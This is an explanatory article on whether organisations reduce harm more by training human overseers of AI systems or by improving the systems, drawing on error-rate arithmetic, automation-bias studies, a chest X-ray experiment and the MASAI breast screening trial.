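# When training human overseers beats improving the AI system

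## What the two investments are and how to compare their returns

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to check, correct or stop what an automated system does. For example, a radiologist reads a chest X-ray that software has already scored, a moderator rules on a post that a classifier has flagged, or a driver watches the road while the car steers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberately monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

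An organisation can also reduce harm by making the AI system err less often. It can compare this investment with training overseers by marginal return, meaning the harm that the next unit of money spent on each would prevent. A hospital may find its radiologists indispensable and still do better to spend its next pound on the software, because training them further would prevent only the harm from the additional errors they would catch.

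### Four things to buy

An overseer is a person whose job is to check, correct or stop what an automated system does. Training, practice and feedback improve an overseer's skill. Selection means hiring or assigning people who are already good at the task, which matters most where people's ability varies widely and practice changes it little. Tooling covers interfaces, alerts, displays of evidence and AI assistants that help an overseer check. The fourth option is a system that makes fewer errors before anyone looks. The line between tooling and the system is blurry. An assistant that highlights a doubtful figure is tooling while a person decides what to do about it, but becomes part of the system once it corrects the figure itself.

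None of this helps an overseer who lacks the power to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Training and tooling mostly improve knowledge, so even a well-trained overseer can't correct anything if the stop button doesn't work.

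### The escape rate

Let p be the error rate: the share of the system's outputs that are wrong or harmful before anyone checks them. Let v be the review share, the share of outputs that a person looks at. If people choose at random which outputs to review, a share v of the errors also lands in front of someone. Let c be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the overseer corrects. Overseers then remove a share vc of all errors and leave 1 − vc. The escape rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through, is

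p(1 − vc).

Two recent papers use versions of this expression. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider the case where people review everything. They write the accuracy of the finished work as 1 − p(1 − q(e)), where p is the chance of a machine error and q(e) is the chance that a checker who puts in effort e corrects it. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) multiplies the rate of undetected errors by the number of outputs to get their total number.

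If a system produces 1,000,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%, it makes 20,000 errors. Overseers who review every output and catch 60% of the errors correct 12,000 and miss 8,000. The table shows what happens when the organisation makes different changes.

| Case | p | v | c | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 100% | 60% | 8,000 |
| Better system | 1.5% | 100% | 60% | 6,000 |
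| Better overseers | 2% | 100% | 75% | 5,000 |
| Better system, less alert overseers | 1.5% | 100% | 50% | 7,500 |
| Spot checks | 2% | 5% | 60% | 19,400 |
| Spot checks, better system | 1.5% | 5% | 60% | 14,550 |
| Spot checks, better overseers | 2% | 5% | 75% | 19,250 |

With full review, the better system stops 2,000 errors and the better overseers stop 3,000. Training is the better investment unless it costs more than 1.5 times as much as improving the system. If overseers become less alert as errors become rarer, and their catch rate falls to 50%, the better system stops only 500 errors.

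A short rule gives the break-even point for full review. Cutting p by a relative share r leaves p(1 − r)(1 − c). Raising the catch rate by g leaves p(1 − c − g). The two are equal when

g = r(1 − c).

Cutting the AI's errors by 25% reduces the number that escape as much as raising the overseers' catch rate from 60% to 70%. The equivalent gain is 2.5 points if overseers already catch 90% of errors, and 20 points if they catch 20%. Each extra point is therefore worth more when overseers are already good, because it removes a larger share of the errors that still escape. This calculation does not account for whether training can produce those last points at a reasonable price.

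The result reverses when people spot-check only one output in twenty. The same training then cuts escapes from 19,400 to 19,250, a drop of less than 1%, and even flawless overseers would let 19,000 errors through. The better system cuts escapes by a quarter because it improves every output.

So the review share, v, often settles the choice however good the training is, and reviewer time limits v. At two minutes each, a million reviews take about 33,000 hours, roughly a year's work for twenty people. Training twenty people costs little. But if the number of outputs grows fiftyfold and the staff doesn't grow, v falls from 100% to 2%. Naito calculates that when the review workload grows by 30% a year and reviewer time stays flat, doubling that time postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. That calculation is theoretical and concerns fields where anyone may submit, such as patent examination.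 A hospital that controls its own caseload can keep v near 100%.

Naito also points out that institutions see and respond to the errors they catch, which can make measurements misleading. In the case of the better system with less alert overseers, the number of caught errors falls from 12,000 to 7,500. A manager might credit the new system with this drop of more than a third, although escaped errors have fallen by only 6%. To separate p from c, someone has to audit a large number of outputs against known answers. Lonkar (2026) calculates in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a thousand.

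### When the overseer makes things worse

An overseer can also change a correct output to a wrong one, a wrongful override. Lonkar asks evaluators to count these separately from errors corrected, errors accepted and cases passed up to someone else. Let w be the share of correct outputs, among those reviewed, that overseers spoil. The share of finished outputs that are wrong is then

p(1 − vc) + (1 − p)vw.

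The second term can be large because there are so many correct outputs, 980,000 in the running example. If overseers spoil one in two hundred of them, they add 4,900 errors to the 8,000 that escape review. If they spoil a little over 1.2%, they add as many errors as they fix. With the better system, that threshold drops to about 0.9%, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil.

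Review also takes time, and Lonkar derives a condition that accounts for this. Reviewing an output is worthwhile only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds the sum of the chance that it will still be wrong after review and the cost of the review as a fraction of the loss from an error. If 1% of reviewed outputs are still wrong and a review costs 0.5% as much as an error, only outputs with more than a 1.5% chance of being wrong are worth reviewing.

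An overseer's performance can be described with two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer catches, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts. Low specificity means more false alarms, which can lead to wrongful overrides. Becoming more suspicious raises an overseer's sensitivity and lowers their specificity without making them better at the job. Suppose an AI makes 20,000 errors in a million outputs, and training raises the catch rate from 60% to 75% only by making overseers more suspicious. They catch 3,000 more errors, but if they also wrongly override an extra 0.3% of correct outputs, they add 2,940 errors and lose nearly all of the gain. A training trial therefore needs to report wrongful overrides as well as catches to show whether overseers became more skilled or just more suspicious.

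Calibration is the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person or system is 90% confident in their answers, nine in ten are correct. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a confident mistake worsens the score far more than a hesitant one.

Overseers can use a system's confidence to direct review toward doubtful outputs. Suppose the 5% of outputs they review then contain 40% of the errors. Escapes fall from 19,400 to 15,200 with no change in the system or the overseers. Training the overseers to a 75% catch rate then prevents another 1,200 escapes, compared with 150 under random spot checks. Calibration alone is not enough for this, because a system that assigns 98% confidence to every output and is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but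 its confidence doesn't show which outputs are more likely to be wrong.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means giving the machine's advice more weight than it deserves, and automation neglect means giving it less. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) define both precisely by comparing people with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. They add a third mistake, signal dependence neglect, in which a person treats the machine's reading and their own as separate evidence although both come from the same image. If a doctor notices a shadow and the software marks the same shadow, the software's mark adds less new evidence than an independent reading would. In their theory, someone who only underweights the advice still gains from seeing it, but someone who ignores the overlap can do worse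 with the advice than without it.

Automation bias lowers the catch rate, and automation neglect increases wrongful overrides. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much neglect can reduce accuracy. Its lie-detection experiment measured the chance of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, where 0.5 is guessing. People advised by a poor model scored 0.57. People advised by an accurate model scored 0.76, but that model scored 0.90 alone, so an organisation would have done better to use it without them.

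Tooling can unintentionally shift the balance between catching and spoiling. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions where confidence was low. Candidate answers from the AI raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but only by 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain small enough to be chance. This help is useful because it makes people better at agreeing with the AI when it is correct, but it does little for the catch rate.

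### Why a better system can mean a worse overseer

In practice, changing p or c often changes the other, although the escape-rate formula treats them as independent. In the running example, the better system leaves more uncaught errors than the old one if the catch rate falls from 60% to below about 47%.

One reason is rarity. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which baggage-screening researchers call the prevalence effect. Attention also fades when nothing happens, and pay can make matters worse. Suppose an employer pays a checker a fixed sum for each correct output. At an error rate of 2%, a checker who goes from catching nothing to catching 60% of errors earns the sum on an extra 1.2% of outputs. At 0.2%, the same effort earns it on only an extra 0.12%, so the sum must be ten times larger to be worth the same effort, and the employer owes it on nearly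 every output. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who conclude, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, that a rational firm may respond by dropping the overseer and accepting occasional failures, or by preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

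In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the last possibility on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and tried to pick the candidates with the strongest mathematics, which Dell'Acqua could check against test scores. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations of differing quality and knew how good theirs were. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, the "good" AI was right about 85% of the time and the "bad" one about 75%. Recruiters with the worse AI spent longer on each résumé, followed the advice less automatically and ended up more accurate than those with the better one. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

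Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people check only when the machine's signal leaves enough doubt to make checking worthwhile. With a more precise machine, checking is worthwhile less often, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes gets through unchecked. The result is good evidence that when p falls, c can fall enough to reverse the gain. It is weaker evidence about a system with a 2% error rate, because both machines were wrong on at least one résumé in seven, and in Dell'Acqua's model the joint result of person and machine recovers as the machine nears perfection.

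Careful overseers may cut back as well. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who stops checking a draft when further checking would take more time than it is expected to save. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. The worker then lets about 0.85% of drafts through with an error, whatever the system's error rate, until that rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. Lowering the system's error rate from 2% to 1.5% therefore saves checking time but prevents no harm, because the share of errors caught falls from about 58% to about 44%. Tools that halve the time needed to find an error roughly halve the number that get through. These results assume an idealised search and a worker who treats time lost downstream as their own. Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, so it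 doesn't directly support the claims about people.

Misjudging the system adds to the loss. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among projects according to how capable they believe the AI is. If they overrate it, they withdraw effort too fast, and over some range a larger AI lowers the pair's combined output. If they underrate it, a larger AI still raises output, but more slowly. Overrating the system is also worse in Lijo's model. With the figures above, an overseer who believes the system is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, while one who believes it is ten times less reliable loses 7. Teaching overseers the true error rate may therefore be worth more than lowering it.

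Even a fully alert overseer may make the same mistakes as the machine. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 safety-related questions to committees of three people and to language models. Without AI help, the committees were right on 62.5% of all the questions but only 36.7% of those that the model Sonnet got wrong. The two figures would have been about the same if the mistakes were unrelated. Committees that saw candidate answers from the AI were right on 20.6% of the questions the model got wrong. The researchers chose questions that were hard for models, and they caution that comparing the helped and unhelped groups does not show that the AI's help caused the difference. Still, a test of overseers on ordinary cases will overstate how many machine errors they catch. People do have an advantage over a second model, because their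 mistakes overlapped less with a model's (a correlation of 0.41) than two models' mistakes overlapped with each other (0.60).

The value of a better system also depends on how much the errors it removes overlap with those overseers already catch. In the earlier example, overseers catch 12,000 of 20,000 errors. If the improvement removes 5,000 errors that they would have caught anyway, they catch 7,000 of the remaining 15,000, and 8,000 still escape. This saves the overseers some work, but an improvement reduces harm only if it removes errors they would have missed.

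### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem, writing about chemical plants and flight decks. She observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever was too hard to automate. The operator's job is then usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

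Automation itself makes both jobs hard to do well. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a controller may handle the plant like a beginner, yet a takeover calls for more skill than usual because something is already wrong. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people build it by acting and seeing the results. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over in seconds has no time to do this. Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer decides faster than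 a person can, using more information, the person cannot check its decisions in real time.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies. In a later paper, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch credits her with foreseeing problems that went on to cause accidents.

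Yin and colleagues would insert a small share of deliberate machine errors among the real outputs and pay a bonus for each one the checker corrects, so that the reward for effort depends on the insertion rate and no longer on p. Bainbridge, however, thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, since operators would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible where inserted errors never reach live operation and a reviewer has time to look, as with labelled images or scanned documents. They conflict in a control room, where an operator who distrusts the machine may redo its work and have less attention left for the plant.

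Bainbridge's paper uses argument and examples to show that overseers need training, but it contains no costings. The need for training can grow while its marginal return falls. As the system improves, overseers' skills become harder to maintain, and each extra percentage point of catch rate prevents fewer errors. With full review, that extra point stops 200 errors in a million outputs when the error rate is 2%, but only 20 when it is 0.2%. Training is still the better investment if skill would collapse without it, because the money then prevents a large fall in the catch rate. It is also better if the rare failures are much the worst ones, as in an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. If errors become ten times rarer but each does ten times the harm, a point of catch rate prevents as much harm as before.

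## Chest X-rays: radiologists who misjudge how much to trust the AI

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray with AI help has to decide how much the AI's prediction should change their own. Agarwal and colleagues measured how well 227 professional radiologists do this. Their AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. To get more accurate readings, a hospital using this AI could try training its radiologists, buying a better AI, or changing who sees the output and when.

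### What the radiologists did

The researchers took 324 past cases from Stanford University's healthcare system. Radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Every radiologist worked under all four combinations. The AI, an academic model from 2019 called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists also gave probabilities, and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

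Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared every answer with the judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. The AI's rank depends on the choice of standard. Against one built from the other participants' answers, it beat only 43% of the radiologists. Its predictions did not improve the radiologists' answers on average under either standard.

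When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. This made them more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one, so their accuracy did not change on average. They also took about 4% longer per reading. Giving them the patient's clinical history improved accuracy more than the AI did, reducing the average distance between their probabilities and the panel's verdict by 4%.

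### Two mistakes in using the advice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. The comparison is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence turns up in patients who have the condition than in patients who don't. An ideal reasoner starts with the odds from their own reading and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the researchers then put a weight on each part:

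log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1). Automation bias means that b is larger than d, and automation neglect means that b is smaller. In the best-fitting version of the model, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave about a quarter of full weight to the AI's evidence and nearly full weight to their own.

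Their second mistake, signal dependence neglect, was to overlook the overlap between the AI's reading and their own. The likelihood ratio in the equation should compare ill and healthy patients whose X-rays looked the same to a given radiologist, but the radiologists behaved as if they were using the ratio for patients in general.

Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, which is close to the average in the study. A radiologist puts its probability at 30% for one patient, and the AI predicts 40%. Compared with the 15% base rate, the AI's prediction looks like evidence for the finding, because it raises the odds from 0.18 to 0.67, a likelihood ratio of 3.8. But suppose that when the radiologist's estimate is around 30%, the AI usually gives patients who have the finding much more than 40%. Its prediction is then weak evidence against the finding, with a true likelihood ratio of, say, 0.8.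 The ideal reasoner multiplies the radiologist's odds of 0.43 by 0.8 and gets odds of 0.34, a probability of 26%.

A radiologist with the estimated weights reaches the opposite conclusion. Each weight is applied as an exponent on the odds, so the radiologist's own 0.43 becomes 0.43^0.88 = 0.47, and the AI's apparent 3.8 becomes 3.8^0.26 = 1.41. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.67, or a probability of 40%. The table adds two other radiologists.

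| Reader of the same X-ray | Likelihood ratio used | b | d | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 26% |
| Underweights the AI, allows for overlap | 0.8 | 0.26 | 1 | 29% |
| Radiologist with the estimated weights | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 40% |
| Trusts the AI fully, ignores overlap | 3.8 | 1 | 1 | 62% |

The difference can change what happens to the patient. The typical radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, so follow-up is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above one in three. The radiologist in the example would not have recommended follow-up without the AI, which matches the ideal reasoner's decision, but does recommend it with the AI.

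The two likelihood ratios pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of the readings. In those readings, the AI's advice moved radiologists further from the panel's verdict.

The last row of the table shows that teaching radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, would make this reading worse. It would be harder but more useful to teach them what a prediction adds to an image they have already studied. The evidence that radiologists neglect the overlap is weaker than the evidence for the other error. When the researchers first corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for over- and underconfidence, the estimates became almost equal (b = 0.60 and d = 0.64), though the version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best.

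### Dividing the cases instead

A hospital could also show radiologists the AI's output for only some cases. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's predicted probability to calculate which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a human reading costs $10 and an AI reading costs nothing, and they varied the cost of a missed finding.

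For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As misses become more expensive, radiologists should take over the cases where the AI is unsure, up to about 51% of all cases. Most of those should go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate way of dividing the cases leads to fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 per case compared with having an unaided radiologist read everything.

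The best division of cases between the AI and radiologists would be very different if radiologists used the AI's advice perfectly. No radiologist would read a case without the AI's prediction, since an ideal reasoner never does worse by seeing more evidence. The AI would still decide nearly all cases alone when a miss costs little. At $10,000 per miss, it would decide only 21% alone, and radiologists who saw its predictions would read the other 79%.

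The same data give a rough upper limit on how much training could help. Averaged over the three groups of readings that Agarwal and colleagues report, the AI's advice left the radiologists' distance from the panel's verdict practically unchanged, while the ideal reasoner would have used it to cut that distance by about 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unaided radiologists were about 0.23 away, so perfect use of the AI might remove a third of their error.

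That ceiling is on the high side, because the statistical model used as the ideal reasoner also corrects radiologists' misplaced confidence in their own readings. On the ranking measure from the lie-detection experiment, which doesn't take confidence into account, the AI alone scored 0.85 and an ideal combination of human and AI scored 0.88. So perfect training would help a hospital that must put a radiologist on every case much more than one that may let the AI decide some cases alone. The second hospital can get part of the benefit by sorting cases between the AI and its radiologists, which also saves money.

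These percentages come from one 2019 model and apply to one finding at a time. A stronger AI would probably take over more cases, leaving fewer readings that training could improve. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they receive only the doubtful ones. Some of the same researchers study this problem in a fact-checking experiment.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol now argue for separate roles for radiologists and AI, in an editorial published by the radiologists' society RSNA. RSNA (2025) quotes Rajpurkar as saying that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence". The MASAI trial in breast screening tested this kind of division of work on real patients.

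### What the experiment leaves open about training

Agarwal and colleagues did not test the effect of training. Every participant received the same written instructions, video, figures on the AI's accuracy and fifty example X-rays with its predictions, then had to pass a short quiz. In the closing survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists therefore made their mistakes after a brief introduction, and a longer course might reduce them.

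Two results from the experiment suggest that such a course would need more than practice or a bonus for accuracy. Thirty-three radiologists from VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, came back for four sessions at least two weeks apart, each including thirty readings with AI help. The effect of AI help on their accuracy was no better in the later sessions than in the first. They practiced without feedback, since the researchers only answered questions and gave technical support. The researchers also offered some radiologists in the other groups a chance at a $120 bonus, which they were more likely to win if they were more accurate, but this made no detectable difference.

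More exposure and modest bonuses therefore don't look worthwhile here. Feedback on individual cases is still a better candidate, because it could show radiologists when the AI had found something new and when it had marked a shadow they had already noticed.

### Better readers or stricter rules

Training can also make people better at reading X-rays with no AI involved. *Missed diagnoses*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), describes a study by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu of how much radiologists differ in this skill. They analysed 4.67 million chest X-rays from US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency rooms. The hospitals assigned cases to radiologists at random, so differences in results came from the radiologists and not from their patients. The researchers counted a pneumonia case as missed if a radiologist cleared a patient who returned within ten days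 and turned out to have it.

Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* attributes this to differences in skill. A radiologist who can't tell the cases apart well, and who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm, sensibly diagnoses more patients, but still misses more cases than a skilled colleague because their judgement is less accurate. Skill accounted for 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia and 78% of the variation in how often they missed it.

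This is why Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that policies that raise skill do better than uniform guidelines. Suppose that 10 patients in 100 have pneumonia. A skilled radiologist diagnoses 12 patients, of whom 9 are ill, and misses 1. A less skilled one diagnoses 20, of whom 7 are ill, and misses 3. Suppose a guideline then requires both to diagnose 12. The less skilled radiologist has to clear 8 more patients, and because they can't reliably tell which ones are healthy, 2 of the 8 are ill. Their false alarms fall from 13 to 7, but their misses rise from 3 to 5. If a miss does as much harm as five false alarms, their total harm rises from the equivalent of 28 false alarms to 32. Raising their skill to their colleague's level would cut it to 8. The guideline changes only how readily a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia, just as making overseers more suspicious changes only how readily they raise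 an alarm.

The pneumonia study shows how much better good radiologists are than weak ones, but not whether a course could close the gap or what it would cost. The most skilled radiologists were generally older and more experienced, so some of their advantage may have taken years to build. They also spent longer on their reports, although the reports were shorter. An employer can give radiologists more time without training them, but at about $10 per reading, that soon becomes expensive.

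### Who gains from AI help

Selecting radiologists who use the AI well would be a cheap alternative if a hospital could identify them in advance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covers 140 of the radiologists in the experiment. On an error scale from 0 to 100, AI help reduced some radiologists' error by up to 1.4 points and increased others' by up to 1.3. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. Together with the pneumonia study, this suggests that hiring senior radiologists gets a hospital better readers, but not necessarily better users of the AI.

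Radiologists' unaided error didn't reliably predict how much they gained from using the AI either. If a radiologist happens to read an X-ray badly, their next attempt at it will usually be better, with or without the AI. Measuring skill and gain on the same X-rays therefore makes weak readers appear to benefit most. Yu and colleagues found a strong link when they did this, but no significant one when they used different patients for the two measurements. A hospital can make the same mistake if it evaluates a training course by how much its worst performers improve. The AI's accuracy did matter, since radiologists did worse when its predictions were wrong.

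*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found a partly different result with all 227 radiologists. Martin scored each answer as right or wrong across fifteen diagnostic tasks and measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and the share of answers they got right. With AI help, the average error rate fell from 9.91% to 9.39%. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were less accurate unaided gained more, by 0.69 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between radiologists). Among radiologists with similar accuracy, the better-calibrated ones gained more, by 0.49 points, which is nearly as large as the average gain.

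The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Accuracy was linked to smaller gains and calibration to larger ones, but more accurate radiologists in this sample also tended to be better calibrated. An analysis that leaves out one measure therefore understates the other's link with gains. When Martin left out calibration, the link between accuracy and smaller gains halved and just missed statistical significance. The finding is tentative, because neither link was significant in a group of 140 radiologists meant to match the earlier sample, even with both measures included.

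What matters to patients is the radiologist's final accuracy, so hiring weaker readers because they gain more would make no sense. Calibration is more promising, because a hospital can measure it with a set of old cases and show radiologists their own scores. However, Martin's figures compare existing radiologists, and someone whose calibration improves through training may not gain in the same way.

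A hospital could also test whether radiologists catch bad advice by mixing known examples of it into a set of test cases. In *Do as AI say* (2021), 28% of radiologists rejected all the incorrect advice they received, while another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Such a test would separate these groups better than their CVs would.

### Cheap changes to what radiologists see

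How the AI's results are presented also affects how well people use them, and the presentation is usually easier to change than the people or the system. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested explanations on 99 physicians. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning tended to diagnose more accurately than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses or those in the control group. The pattern was similar for easy and difficult cases.

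*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2023) tested two even simpler changes. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI the first time. The other three times, they saw what they believed were AI results, twelve of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. On X-rays that the supposed AI wrongly cleared, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% without it to 33.0% with it. The miss rate was 20.7% when the display also outlined suspicious areas on the X-rays that the supposed AI flagged.

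The other change was whether radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file or delete it. On X-rays that the supposed AI wrongly flagged, they ordered an unnecessary scan 86.0% of the time if they believed the result would be kept, and 80.5% if they believed it would be deleted. Radiologists may find it harder to disagree with a machine when the disagreement is on record and could later count against them.

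The outline is a display setting and deleting results is a policy, so both cost very little. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six radiologists. But even with the outline, they missed more than seven times as many of the cases the AI wrongly cleared as they had without AI. A system that wrongly clears fewer X-rays would prevent those misses without requiring radiologists to resist its advice.

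## Breast cancer screening: gains from a better system and workflow

In breast screening, radiologists read breast X-rays (mammograms) from women who mostly have no symptoms, and recall those with suspicious images for more tests. About five or six women in a thousand have a cancer that the readers can find. Radiologists have used software to help with this work since the late 1990s, at first with disappointing results.

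### The first generation of software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare and Medicaid covered it by 2002. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, US radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008.

By then, there was already evidence against CAD. Fenton and colleagues studied community clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used it. A 2011 study found that CAD led to more recalls without finding a larger share of cancers, and in 2015 Lehman and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy.

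A smaller experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, suggests why. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later developed cancer between screenings. With CAD, the share of cancer cases they flagged rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. If the same changes occurred in 10,000 ordinary women, 50 of them with cancer, radiologists using CAD would find about five more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women. The software had marked 82% of the healthy cases, so its marks were weak evidence of cancer and mostly made the radiologists more suspicious.

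### How the MASAI workflow divides the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a newer system on about 106,000 women in Sweden in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and the second sees the first one's verdict. For the other half, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe these steps:

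1. The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. Radiologists see the score from the start, but first read the images without the AI's marks. If the score is 8 or higher, they then turn on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
4. The software flags the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
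5. Radiologists make every final decision, and can refer difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decide together.

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms if they knew cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was likely. An interim analysis shows how well the score sorted about 40,000 women in the AI group.

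| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist therefore read only the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the cancers found. These figures exclude cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which were only discovered later.

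### The final results

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and they were the trial's main outcome. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table adds counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

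| Outcome | AI workflow | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI workflow needed 44% fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, it saved about 970 hours of radiologists' time. The team hasn't yet published its cost analysis, so it is unclear how much of this saving the price of the software would offset.

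The new workflow met the trial's safety standard, which allowed at most 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the new workflow, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that the workflow prevents these cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the 65 additional cancers diagnosed in the AI group probably had undiagnosed counterparts in the other group. Some of those would be found at the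 next screening, and others might never cause harm.

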